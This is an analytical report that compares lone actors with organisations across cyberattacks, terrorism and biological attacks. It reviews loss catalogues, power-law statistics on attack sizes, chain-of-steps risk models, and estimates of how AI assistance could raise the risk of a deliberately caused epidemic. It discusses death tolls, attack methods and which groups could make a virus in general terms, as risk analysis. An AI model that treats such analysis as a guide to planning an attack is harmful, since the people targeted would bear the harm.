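| Author not established | 11, including SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Conficker | $266.3 billion | 75% |
| Accident | 1: the 2024 CrowdStrike outage | $1.7 billion | Under 1% |

Nobody has publicly established who wrote the programs that caused three-quarters of the total damage. Lone hobbyists probably wrote some of the worms of the early 2000s. But SoBig and MyDoom left infected computers open to misuse by spammers, which suggests that someone hoped to make money from them. Each could have been the work of one programmer, a few partners or a criminal business.

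Yaha is also hard to classify. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* gives $40 billion in its title as the total for states, which matches the sum for Yaha, WannaCry and NotPetya. The worm arose from the conflict between India and Pakistan in 2002 and 2003, but patriotic hackers can support a government without acting on its orders. Yaha accounts for more than half of the $40 billion, so most of the total depends on an uncertain attribution and a single loss estimate.

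Johansmeyer's rule that an event must have many victims excludes some of the costliest attacks by states and criminals, namely those on Bybit, Jaguar Land Rover and the credit bureau Equifax. The 2017 Equifax breach cost $1.4 billion, and US prosecutors blamed it on Chinese military hackers. Johansmeyer also applies the rule unevenly. The list includes Change Healthcare and CDK, which supplies software to car dealers, because attacks on them hurt thousands of customers, but the Jaguar attack also disrupted thousands of other businesses. Adding the three missing attacks would raise the total by about $5 billion to $6 billion, which is too little to change the overall pattern.

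### Weak estimates from the early 2000s

In *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service review of the available figures on cyber losses, Cashell, Jackson and colleagues traced most of the numbers in the press to two consultancies, mi2g in Britain and Computer Economics in California. Both firms extrapolated from limited data using models that outsiders could not inspect. Cashell and colleagues called these methods "basically anecdotal" and noted that both firms sold security services.

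The two firms, mi2g and Computer Economics, agreed closely on some attacks. Both put damage from ILOVEYOU at $8.75 billion, and their estimates for Melissa were within $10 million of each other. But mi2g estimated $30.9 billion for SoBig and $14.9 billion for Klez, while Computer Economics estimated $1.1 billion and $750 million. The firms may have defined the outbreaks differently, but estimates that differ by a factor of 20 to 30 are too far apart to average meaningfully. Their agreement on ILOVEYOU and Melissa might only mean that they shared a source.

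Johansmeyer relies heavily on mi2g's estimates, using them to choose among competing figures for SoBig, Klez and Swen and to support the figure for MyDoom. These four worms account for $203.5 billion, or 57 percent of the catalogue's total. Johansmeyer considers mi2g the most credible source available and treats Computer Economics as an outlier. Using Computer Economics' figures for just SoBig and Klez would cut the total by about $109 billion.

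The consultancies' estimates were unreliable partly because companies had good reasons to hide their losses, such as the risk of lawsuits and of alarming customers. There was also no standard method for pricing an hour without email. When the Census Bureau tested a survey on computer security, fewer than half of the companies responded.

### Whether organizations and states have replaced individuals

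The evidence only partly supports the first half of the common account, in which individuals caused multibillion-dollar losses around 2000 and criminal organizations and states have dominated since. The catalogue attributes $38.5 billion in losses to identified individuals, of which $32.3 billion is from ILOVEYOU. That figure is based on Johansmeyer's choice of $15 billion, in dollars of the time, from the top of the range of estimates. The consultancies' shared figure of $8.75 billion would put ILOVEYOU's cost at about $19 billion in 2025 dollars, still more than NotPetya's $13 billion, while the lowest early estimate would put it at about $0.2 billion. No other attack by a known individual comes close to the higher estimates, although Melissa may have cost more than $1 billion.

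The second half has better support. Criminal groups or states probably carried out every catalogued attack since 2013. States account for about 80 percent of the $22.8 billion in losses, almost all of it from the two attacks of 2017. The attacks on Bybit, Equifax and Jaguar Land Rover mostly fit too. The young suspects in the British retail attacks suggest that people with little money and no formal organization can still cause large losses, though they may have used tools from an established ransomware gang.

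In the catalogue, however, the early worms did more damage than organizations and states do now. Attacks from 1998 to 2004 cost about $293 billion, or $42 billion a year, compared with about $2 billion a year from 2013 to 2024. Without SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, the early total would be about $90 billion, still four times the later total. So the decline in widespread attacks does not depend only on mi2g's largest numbers, though it does depend on ILOVEYOU and several worms whose damage estimates are poorly sourced.

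The catalogue also leaves out attacks that cost less than $800 million. These include thousands of ransomware attacks, frauds and thefts, and their combined cost could be larger than that of the famous attacks. Annual totals for cybercrime have the same problems as the early worm estimates, so it isn't safe to conclude that cyberattacks as a whole have become less costly.

### Why the large worms became rarer

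Johansmeyer says that the fall in losses since 2008 still needs rigorous research and that guessing is easy. The explanations below fit the timing of events, but nobody has separated their effects.

The early worms spread widely because many computers ran the same software, so an author could use one weakness against many of them. In 1988 about three-quarters of the computers on the internet ran some version of the UNIX operating system, and the Morris worm attacked flaws in one common family of it. In 2000, 7 of the 20 federal agencies that GAO contacted escaped widespread infection by ILOVEYOU, mostly because they did not use Microsoft Outlook for email.

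Automatic updates have since made many weaknesses short-lived. MyDoom and Sasser both appeared in early 2004. That August, Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default and pushed users to accept automatic security fixes. The protection is incomplete because many organizations still delay updates. WannaCry used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed about two months before the attack.

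Software updates also became a new way for attacks and accidents to damage many machines at once. NotPetya spread through a compromised update to accounting software used in Ukraine. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage was an accident, caused by a faulty update from the security company itself. Breaking into a trusted supplier usually takes more planning than writing an email worm, which may favor states and well-organized groups.

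Attackers' goals changed once they could make money from their attacks. De Guzman wanted only free internet access and had no practical way to collect payment from millions of victims. Cryptocurrency later made it possible to collect large ransoms from strangers. A gang earns more from one company that cannot afford to stop work than from a worm that locks millions of computers whose owners will not pay, as WannaCry's small takings illustrate. Thieves who steal bank passwords have even more reason to avoid attention. Criminals may therefore cause less disruption than the worm writers did while taking far more money.

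Changes in how people measured damage may also explain part of the decline. The companies and websites that produced enormous estimates for early worms did not apply the same methods to later attacks. Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts four events over 16 months at only $5.7 billion in total. For MOVEit, a 2023 data theft that affected thousands of organizations, some analysts multiplied the number of stolen records by a standard cost per record and got up to $15.8 billion. Johansmeyer checked this against what insurers expected to pay and used $1 billion instead, but nobody can now make the same check for SoBig.

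### Spread beyond what the author intended

Both individuals and governments have lost control of their attacks. Morris expected his worm to spread slowly, and de Guzman says he never meant the Love Bug to leave the Philippines. The people who attacked PlayStation ended up disrupting Twitter. NotPetya's victims in at least 65 countries had no part in Russia's war with Ukraine, and some were Russian companies. WannaCry might have spread much further if Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, had not accidentally activated a switch in its code that stopped it within a day.

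Other people's changes can also add to the damage. GAO reported at least 14 versions of ILOVEYOU within two weeks, including one that could overwrite files a computer needs to run. Whoever made those versions needed only a copy of the program, not de Guzman's skill, and the same was true of the people who reused Mirai. WannaCry relied on a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and that an unknown group had stolen and published. Ranking attackers' skill by the damage that followed is therefore misleading, since some of them relied on others for the hardest part.

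Skill mattered more for precision. Stuxnet reached about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but did almost no harm outside its target because its makers designed it to act only on particular equipment. That took detailed knowledge of the plant and probably a government's resources. Russia also had skilled programmers, but NotPetya had no comparable limits. The GRU may have been careless, or it may have considered the wider damage acceptable.

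In the formula for added risk, the chance that an attack succeeds is separate from the damage that follows. Whether a worm works depends on its author's ability, but how far it spreads also depends on how many computers share the flaw and how quickly their owners respond. An estimate of the damage a novice could do with a worm should therefore account for the state of the network as well as the novice's ability. A targeted theft like the one from Bybit is different, because the loss is limited to what the victim holds and the attacker must know how to reach it.

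### Few documented deaths

Very few people are known to have died because of cyberattacks. In 2020 a patient in Germany died after an ambulance had to bypass a hospital in Düsseldorf that ransomware had disabled, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay caused the death. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a long wait for a blood test, after a ransomware attack on its pathology supplier, had contributed to a patient's death. Researchers who compared English hospitals during WannaCry found no significant rise in deaths.

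Statistical studies suggest that case reports miss some deaths. Economists at the University of Minnesota compared American hospitals before and after ransomware attacks and estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. The patients were already seriously ill, so doctors could not easily have identified which of them would have lived without the attacks. Righetti's figures imply a value of a little over $8 million per death, which makes 67 deaths equivalent to about $560 million. That is less than a fifth of what the Change Healthcare attack cost UnitedHealth.

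## Attack-size statistics and what a short record can show

Rankings of types of attacker by damage often depend on one or two events. Without ILOVEYOU, identified individuals would rank well behind both states and criminal groups in the catalogue of cyber losses. Terrorism with ordinary weapons provides a much larger sample, with thousands of deadly attacks. Researchers have used it to study whether lone actors or groups kill more people per attack, and how often very large attacks happen.

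### Deaths per attack

*Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) compared group attacks from the Global Terrorism Database with lone attacks from a list by the sociologist Ramón Spaaij, covering 15 developed countries from 1970 to 2010. According to Phillips's 2016 article for Good Authority, *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?*, the average group attack killed almost one person and the typical lone attack about half as many. The averages are low because most terrorist attacks kill nobody. In a statistical model that controlled for other explanations, groups were still deadlier in most countries, but lone wolves were deadlier in the United States.

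Phillips attributes the American result to counterterrorism that makes organized attacks unusually hard. Agencies monitor phone calls and internet traffic, and the FBI can follow an organization across state lines, while Europe has no equivalent police force. But American lone wolves also killed more people than lone wolves elsewhere, and surveillance of groups does not explain that. Phillips suggests that easier access to high-capacity weapons or imitation of earlier shootings might explain it. If the main reason for the American result is that accomplices attract attention, an AI system that replaced an accomplice could help an attacker stay hidden. If the main reason is guns, we can learn little from the American result about weapons that are hard to get.

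Alakoc (2017), in *Competing to Kill*, studied only suicide attacks and found that they killed more people when an organization helped plan and carry them out. Alakoc reasoned that organizations use rewards to keep bombers committed to their missions. In *When Suicide Kills*, Alakoc also studied more than 400 suicide attacks from 1998 to 2015 and found that those with several attackers killed the most people. Suicide attacks made up only 3 percent of the 156,772 terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2015, but the political scientist Robert Pape found that they killed an average of 13 people each between 1980 and 2001, compared with one for other attacks.

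Phillips and Alakoc disagree only about the United States, where suicide bombings are rare. Alakoc's results on suicide bombings do not necessarily apply to shootings, which may explain the exception Phillips finds for the United States.

Some groups try to avoid casualties, so to compare only attackers who meant to kill, Turner, Chermak and Freilich used 230 incidents from a database of extremist crime in the United States, each with at least one death. For every ten people lone actors killed, members of formal or informal groups killed about six, and people acting with others outside any clear group killed four. The gap was wider when injuries were included, with group members causing about three casualties for every ten caused by lone actors. Leaving out 9/11 and the Oklahoma City bombing did not change the order, though most of the differences in deaths were marginal.

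There are two problems with using this result to say that lone actors are more dangerous. The sample includes only attacks that killed someone, and lone actors may fail to kill anyone more often. Turner and colleagues also held constant the type of weapon, the number of attackers and whether the attack was a suicide mission, which are some of the main advantages an organization can provide. Their comparison is therefore closer to one between a lone gunman and a group member with the same gun than to one between lone actors and groups.

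There is some evidence that lone actors fail more often. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) compared 143 convicted extremists who had acted alone, in pairs or in groups. (This Binder is not the START researcher.) According to *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (Jacques, 2024), the lone actors were the least effective at carrying out attacks. The sample leaves out attackers who died, and they were probably among the more effective ones.

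Vision of Humanity's *Terrorism spreads as lone wolf attacks dominate the West* reports, from the Global Terrorism Index, that lone actors carried out 93 percent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West, but that 98 percent of all terrorism deaths in 2024 were in conflict zones. Lone actors therefore commit most of the fatal attacks in a region that accounts for few terrorism deaths.

### What individuals have done with ordinary means

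Averages don't show how deadly the worst cases were, so the table lists some of the deadliest attacks in which one person used fire, a vehicle, guns or an aircraft. It includes attackers with no political motive, and the death tolls exclude the attackers.

| Attack | Means | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Daegu, South Korea, 2003 | Fire on a subway train | 192 |
| Germanwings Flight 9525, 2015 | Airliner crashed by its co-pilot | 149 |
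| Happy Land club, New York, 1990 | Fire | 87 |
| Nice, France, 2016 | Truck | 86 |
| Norway, 2011 | Bomb and guns | 77 |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | Guns | 60 |
| Orlando, 2016 | Guns | 49 |
| LAM Mozambique Flight 470, 2013 | Airliner crashed by its captain | 32 |

French courts later convicted several people of helping the driver in Nice, so that attack may not have been entirely the work of one person.

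Each of the top six attacks killed more people than the Nanjing and Wakayama poisonings and the anthrax letters combined (roughly 50 deaths). None of the six required scientific training. The toll depended mostly on how many people the attacker could reach at once and how easily those people could escape. In Daegu, most of the victims were on a second train that pulled in beside the burning one.

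Andreas Lubitz, the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed his airliner, is the clearest case of one person with access to a powerful system. He was an insider whose employer had given him the training, the aircraft and the passengers. He locked his captain out of the cockpit using a door that airlines had reinforced after 9/11 to stop hijackers. Seven months later, the Islamic State's branch in Sinai bombed a Russian airliner and killed all 224 people on board. The lone employee and the organized group caused disasters of similar size because each destroyed one full aircraft.

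That also limits what such an attacker can do. Righetti's example of a catastrophe, 100,000 deaths, is more than 500 times the toll in Daegu. No attack with a truck, a gun or a single aircraft has come near that number, and good advice from an AI system about any of these methods would not change how many people are exposed to an attack, such as the number of passengers on a train.

### Why a few attacks dominate the totals

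Adult heights cluster around an average, so one very tall person hardly affects the average height of a crowd. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of city populations, a few very large values make up much of the total. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates the difference with the heights of Americans. If they varied the way city populations do, with the same average as now, about 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

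They found that deaths from terrorist attacks follow this kind of pattern. In their data, 9,101 deadly attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each, while the largest killed 2,749. They described the larger attacks with a power law:

frequency of attacks that kill x people ∝ x^(−α)

The exponent α (alpha) controls how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and put α at 2.4, give or take 0.1, for attacks that killed ten or more people. There were 994 of those. The share of them that killed at least x people is then:

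share = (x ÷ 10)^(−1.4)

Adding up all the attacks of size x or larger lowers the exponent by one, from 2.4 to 1.4. Doubling x makes attacks of at least that size about 2.6 times rarer. The table applies the formula to the 994 attacks.

| Deaths | Share of attacks at least this large | Expected number among 994 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 994 |
| 100 | 1 in 25 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 630 | 1.6 |
| 2,749 (New York on 9/11) | 1 in 2,600 | 0.38 |
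| 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 0.0025 |

An expected number of 0.38 means about a 32 percent chance of at least one such attack in the 40 years. Clauset and Woodard's fuller estimates, fitted to data that excluded 9/11, ranged from 11 to 35 percent. They concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier, even though it killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack in their data.

Under this power law, half of the attacks that kill at least ten people kill 16 or fewer, but the average death toll is 35. The deadliest 1 percent account for about 27 percent of the deaths, and the deadliest 10 percent for about half. A short list of past attacks will usually lack the rare attacks that raise the average, so an analyst who uses one to estimate the damage term in the formula for added risk will usually get too low a figure.

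The choice of curve affects these results. Clauset and colleagues rejected a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster than a power law's. But Clauset and Woodard could not rule it out, and it gave them their lowest estimate, 11 percent. The last row of the table is the least reliable because the two curves are close together over the range of past attacks and separate beyond it. That row extends a curve for bombs and guns to an attack 36 times larger than any in the data. A contagious disease spreads differently, and there is no particular reason for it to follow the same curve. Choosing a curve is also difficult for cyber losses. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a paper on insurance risk, warns that a power law can appear to fit when another heavy-tailed curve describes the data better.

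Other statisticians, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), doubted that the estimates were as precise as they looked. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, they tested Clauset and Woodard's method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. The method's 90 percent confidence intervals should have contained that answer 90 percent of the time, but in two of the six tests they did so only 64 and 71 percent of the time. They also objected to the assumption that the distribution of attack sizes stays the same across all countries and decades.

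White (2013), in a comment on the same paper, used assassinations of American presidents to show how forecasts from past data can fail when conditions change. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecast from past data would have predicted none in the next 40 years. Three were assassinated between 1865 and 1901. A forecast made in 1902 from the previous 40 years would have predicted about five more in the twentieth century, but there was one.

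### How one attack can reverse a ranking

*Politically Motivated Killers*, a count by the libertarian Cato Institute, lists 3,577 people killed by terrorists in the United States from 1975 to 2025. The 9/11 attacks killed 2,979 of them, so organized groups caused at least 83 percent of the deaths. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 of the remaining 598, more than any other single attack. Timothy McVeigh built that bomb with help from Terry Nichols, so the two were a small cell. Lone gunmen killed another 49 people in Orlando and 23 in El Paso.

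Removing the two largest attacks, 9/11 and Oklahoma City, reverses Cato's ranking of ideologies by number of deaths. Islamists account for 87 percent of all the deaths and right-wing attackers for 10 percent. Without those two attacks, right-wing attackers account for 45 percent and Islamists for 32 percent.

Lone actors' averages are just as sensitive to a single large attack. Spaaij counted 198 lone attacks that killed 123 people, an average of 0.62 deaths per attack. War on the Rocks compares this with 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the same countries and notes that adding Anders Breivik's attack in Norway would not have closed the gap. But it would have raised the lone average to about 1.0, roughly level with the "almost one" death per group attack in Phillips's data. Those data end in 2010, so they exclude Breivik's attack in July 2011.

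Chemical and biological attacks are the most extreme example. Clauset and colleagues had only 19, averaging 274 casualties each, including injuries. Their figure for Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, 5,012, accounts for 96 percent of the total, and they noted that it was too high. The other 18 attacks total only 196 casualties, about 11 each, so the data must omit the 751 people whom the Rajneeshees made ill in Oregon. The exponent for these weapons was 1.5, which indicates a much heavier tail than for bombs or guns, but an estimate that depends so heavily on one doubtful number cannot support a forecast. Clauset and Woodard later estimated a 2.3 percent chance of a chemical or biological attack on the scale of 9/11 over the 40 years, with an interval from zero to 8.5 percent.

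Chance alone can produce a large gap in total deaths between two types of attacker. Suppose lone actors and groups each carried out 100 attacks that killed at least ten people, and the same power law described both. Each type would have about a one in seven chance of at least one attack that killed more than 1,000. If only one type had such an attack, its death toll would probably be much higher, and an analyst could easily conclude that it was more dangerous.

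Clauset and Woodard do not separate attacks by type of attacker. They report that the power-law pattern seems to hold whatever an organization's size, age or experience, but organizations that share the pattern may still have different exponents, and lone actors have no organization to measure.

### Fifty years without a catastrophe

No non-state chemical or biological attack in the past 50 years has come close to killing 100,000 people, but this record is too short to show that an attack on that scale is nearly impossible.

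Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is the same every year. Call it r. The chance of 50 quiet years in a row is then:

chance of no event = (1 − r)^50

If r were 6 percent, the chance of a record this quiet would be about 5 percent. A higher rate would make it even less likely, so 6 percent a year is the 95 percent upper bound. A common shortcut for this bound is to divide three by the number of years. Six percent a year means one catastrophe every 17 years on average. The record rules out a higher frequency at the 95 percent confidence level, but almost nobody thought catastrophes were that frequent.

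The record is much less useful for telling small rates apart. Rates of 0.15 percent and 1 percent a year are both in the range that risk models such as Righetti's use. The chance of 50 quiet years is 93 percent at the lower rate and 61 percent at the higher one, so a quiet half-century is likely under both, even though one rate is nearly seven times the other. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should, after seeing the record, give the lower one a probability of only about 60 percent. It would take about 350 quiet years to favor the lower rate by 20 to 1.

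The same arithmetic applies to the years after an AI system comes into wide use. If AI raised the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.15 to 1 percent, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from 98.5 to 90 percent. Such a decade would therefore be poor evidence that the system was safe. Similarly, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 between 2012 and 2021 if terrorism continued at its 2007 level. No such attack happened, but that was the more likely result on all their curves, so it does little to show which curve was right.

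Assuming a constant rate also makes the record look more informative than it is. Fifty years ago, far fewer people could work with microbes and nobody had an AI system to advise them, so the early part of the record is weak evidence about the present.

Counting attacks instead of years does not help much. START recorded 28 biological attacks by ideological attackers between 1990 and 2024, none of them catastrophic. The 95 percent upper bound on the chance that such an attack becomes a catastrophe is therefore about 10 percent. If individuals had carried out four of the 28, the bound for individuals would be 53 percent. That is implausibly high, but the evidence against it is the weapons that attackers chose, mostly toxins, and not the number of attacks.

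### Which comparisons hold up

A simple test of any ranking of attacker types is to remove the largest event and see whether the order changes. This shows how much the ranking depends on one event that might easily not have happened, or that a different type of attacker might match tomorrow. The largest event still matters, since the rarest attacks may account for much of the expected harm.

The gap in chemical weapons deaths between armies and terrorists does not depend on any single attack. The gas deaths of the First World War came from many attacks, and no single non-state attack could have closed the gap without being a catastrophe itself. The gap between the Syrian government and non-state attackers, however, depends on Ghouta. Without that attack, the Syrian total falls to about 360 deaths, below START's count of 546 for non-state attackers.

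Alakoc's work on suicide attacks and the English and Welsh data on failed plots support Phillips's finding that groups are deadlier per attack than lone actors outside the United States. This evidence reasonably supports the direction of the difference but not a precise ratio, because one Norwegian attacker's death toll could erase most of the difference. The evidence for the American exception is weaker because it comes from one country, and nobody has separated the effect of policing from the effect of guns.

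Evidence about individuals' worst attacks is firmer because it does not depend on any one case. Several people acting alone, in different countries and for different reasons, have each killed between about 50 and 200 others with ordinary means. It is less clear that groups' larger maximum, the nearly 3,000 deaths on 9/11, reflects greater ability. Groups have carried out many more attacks, and a larger sample from a heavy-tailed distribution tends to have a larger maximum even if each attack is no more dangerous. There are also physical limits on how many people one person can kill with trucks and guns, but those limits would not apply to a contagious disease.

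The record contains no catastrophic biological attacks by either lone actors or organized groups. The upper bound of 6 percent a year applies to both, so the record does not show which is more likely to carry one out.

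## Risk models and forecasts of who would cause a catastrophe

The historical record can't show who is most likely to cause a biological catastrophe, so some researchers have built models. They divide an attack into steps, estimate each type of attacker's probability of completing each step, and multiply these probabilities. In these models, the type most likely to cause a catastrophe depends mostly on how hard the hardest steps are and how many people of each type would try.

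### A chain of steps

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the many people with few resources or the handful of powerful actors pose the greater biological risk. In their model, an actor must complete a chain of N steps from intending harm to causing the biological event. Power among actors follows a power law like the one for attack sizes, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones. An actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, staying close to zero for weak actors, climbing steeply in the middle and leveling off near certainty for the strongest.

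The steps are independent, so the chance of completing them all is the chance of completing one, multiplied by itself N times. If p(x) is the chance that an actor of power x completes one step, then:

expected attacks by actors of power x = number of actors of power x × p(x)^N

Suppose there are a million novices who complete each step of an attack 10 percent of the time, 10,000 specialists who complete it 50 percent of the time, and 100 large organizations that complete it 90 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, as is the assumption that everyone attempts an attack. The table gives the expected number of successful attacks by each category.

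| Steps | Novices | Specialists | Organizations | Organizations' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 90 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 81 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 100 | 625 | 66 | 8% |
| 6 | 1 | 156 | 53 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.01 | 39 | 43 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 10 | 35 | 78% |

Each extra step reduces novices' successes to 10% of what they were, specialists' to 50%, and organizations' to 90%. With ten steps, a novice's chance of finishing is one in ten billion, and organizations carry out most of the attacks even though there are 10,000 novices for every organization. With four steps, novices carry out more attacks than organizations, and the total number of attacks is about 18 times as high as with ten steps.

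Sandberg and Nelson reached the same two conclusions in general form. If a biological event happened, its perpetrator would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are much more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. An AI system would reduce the number of steps if it completed one for its user. In the example, that would make a novice ten times as likely to succeed and an organization only 1.1 times as likely.

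The example also assumes that everyone is equally willing to attack, and there is no reason to expect willingness to rise with power as ability does. Several powerful governments built biological weapons and never used them. If novices were 100 times as willing to attack as organizations, novices would remain the greater risk in chains of up to six steps instead of four.

When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits an actor the most. Suppose that everyone, weak or strong, has a 90 percent chance of completing each of the ten steps except the hardest. Those nine easier steps together stop about 61 percent of attempts, but they stop the same share for every actor, so only the hardest step affects who is most likely to succeed. An AI system that made the nine easier steps trivial would multiply the number of successful attacks by at most 2.6 and leave the ranking of attackers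 unchanged.

### Testing whether a disease would spread

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the overwhelmingly hard step in causing a biological catastrophe is finding out whether an engineered organism would spread outside the laboratory. How an organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 25 genes, while its human hosts have about 27,000. It became a pandemic largely because people without obvious symptoms could pass it on, and nobody could have predicted that from the virus's genes alone. Montague compares the problem to solving Y = X + 7 with no other information, which even a superintelligent AI system could not do. An attacker would have to test the organism in real or very similar conditions, which is slow and expensive.

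Montague considers this step tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the ones before it. The estimate is theoretical because, according to Montague, there are no empirical data. Montague concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could make a biological weapon with global effects. Montague therefore argues that governments should concentrate on detecting large weapons programs, which leave many traces, instead of restricting the many people who use biotechnology.

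Sandberg and Nelson found that the likely perpetrator is powerful unless the chain is short, and that an especially hard step limits everyone who cannot complete it. Montague's claim about testing, if correct, is therefore an example of their result. Montague presents it as a correction, attributing to them the view that weak actors as a class are most of the danger, but they did not conclude that in general.

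With the invented numbers, an attack with three steps has 1,000 expected successes by novices, 1,250 by specialists and 73 by organizations. If there is a fourth step that novices complete once in a million tries, specialists once in 10,000 and organizations once in ten, organizations account for about 98 percent of the expected successes.

The argument is weaker for smaller disasters. Montague argues that weapons with global effects must be novel, because doctors already have vaccines, tests and experience for known diseases. But a familiar disease can still kill many people before those defenses work, and Righetti counts any outbreak with more than 10,000 excess deaths as an epidemic. An attacker could also release an untested organism. Montague plausibly expects this to fail for any truly novel organism, but an attacker who doesn't mind failing may try anyway, and a small chance of success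 matters when the possible toll is in the millions.

### Righetti's estimates

Righetti's model of a lone-actor epidemic (which includes cells of up to five people) is also a chain, but with estimates for each link. It multiplies six factors:

1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
2. the share who could make a virus in a working laboratory
3. the share of those who would get past real-world obstacles such as the police
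4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimated the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. The model covers a baseline without advanced AI and a future in which an AI system has crossed both parts of Righetti's proposed threshold (laboratory help and attack planning) and nobody has added safeguards.

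With AI, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by an attack rises from a baseline of 0.15 percent to about 1.0 percent. The 90 percent ranges are 0.02 to 1.4 percent for the baseline and 0.15 to 13 percent with AI, so the high end of the baseline range is above the central estimate with AI. Estimated deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). The estimated number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000.

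These figures are medians from simulations that repeatedly drew each factor at random from its plausible range. The averages would be higher, because several factors are high at once in a few of the simulations. If baseline deaths follow a log-normal distribution with the published range, their average is about four times their median. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year may therefore understate the average, even if every input is right.

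In a further scenario, AI also helps find a virus that would spread, which is close to the step that Montague thinks AI cannot make easier. The threshold for this scenario is that an expert team produces a design that a panel of judges thinks is likely to rival COVID-19. Righetti then raises the chance that a release becomes an epidemic from 20 to 30 percent and the average number of deaths from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3 percent, but deaths rise to 52,000 a year. If Montague is right that nobody can judge from a design whether a virus would spread, the panel's opinion would be poor evidence that the threshold had been crossed.

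### What the reviewers thought

Eleven reviewers made their own estimates in March and April 2025. Six were experts, including Gary Ackerman, who with Pinson had found lone actors less ambitious and less sophisticated than organizations. The other five were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. The medians for all eleven were lower than Righetti's, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The experts alone started higher and saw less effect from AI, with deaths rising from 5,000 to 7,000 a year.

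This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The reviewers read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which may have pulled their estimates toward Righetti's. Some of them also gave 90 percent ranges that did not overlap, so the group's median hides strong disagreement. The reviewers' typical ranges widened with each real-world assumption, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

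In a larger survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters had answered similar questions without seeing Righetti's numbers. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from about 0.3 percent to about 2 percent in a comparable AI scenario. Righetti suggests that their figures were higher partly because they also counted laboratory accidents. The survey is better independent support, although both groups were judging an event that has never happened.

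### Which level of education supplies the risk

Righetti does not report how the risk with AI divides between the three groups, but it can be calculated from the inputs. The first four rows of the table are Righetti's estimates. The other rows, calculated by multiplying those estimates, show each group's yearly chance of releasing a working virus and its share of the total.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
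|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past real-world obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.60% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |
| Share of the total | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

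Multiplying the total chance of an attack by the 20 percent chance that it becomes an epidemic gives about 0.16 percent without AI and 1.1 percent with it, close to the published figures. Without AI, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, although science graduates outnumber them by more than 130 to one. With AI, science graduates account for about 60 percent of the risk and PhDs for about a fifth. Sandberg and Nelson predicted this shift for a chain of steps that gets easier.

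Righetti's summary table mislabels the row on real-world obstacles as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". The detailed estimates call the same numbers a success rate, and the instructions to reviewers describe the factor as "not being caught". Only a success rate fits the results. If 67 percent of PhDs and 26 percent of the others were caught, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 2.7 percent instead of 1.05. The summary also gives 33 percent where the detailed table gives 26, but using 33 changes the shares only slightly, to 70 percent for PhDs without AI and 63 percent for science graduates with it.

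The proposed laboratory trial would directly test only one of the changes between the two situations, the rise in science graduates' success from 1 to 11 percent. That change alone would produce about a third of the added risk. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the PhDs' laboratory success and raise everyone else's tenfold, and that twice as many people outside the PhD group would try because they would expect to do better. Without this last assumption, the added risk would be a little more than half as large. A trial with paid volunteers could not test that assumption, because it concerns people who want to kill.

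Righetti leaves the row on real-world obstacles unchanged, even though the AI system in this scenario also helps with planning, because two effects should roughly cancel. Someone who can make a virus without AI is probably unusually capable and determined, and so also better at avoiding the police. With AI, less exceptional people would be able to make one, and they would need the planning help to do as well against real-world obstacles.

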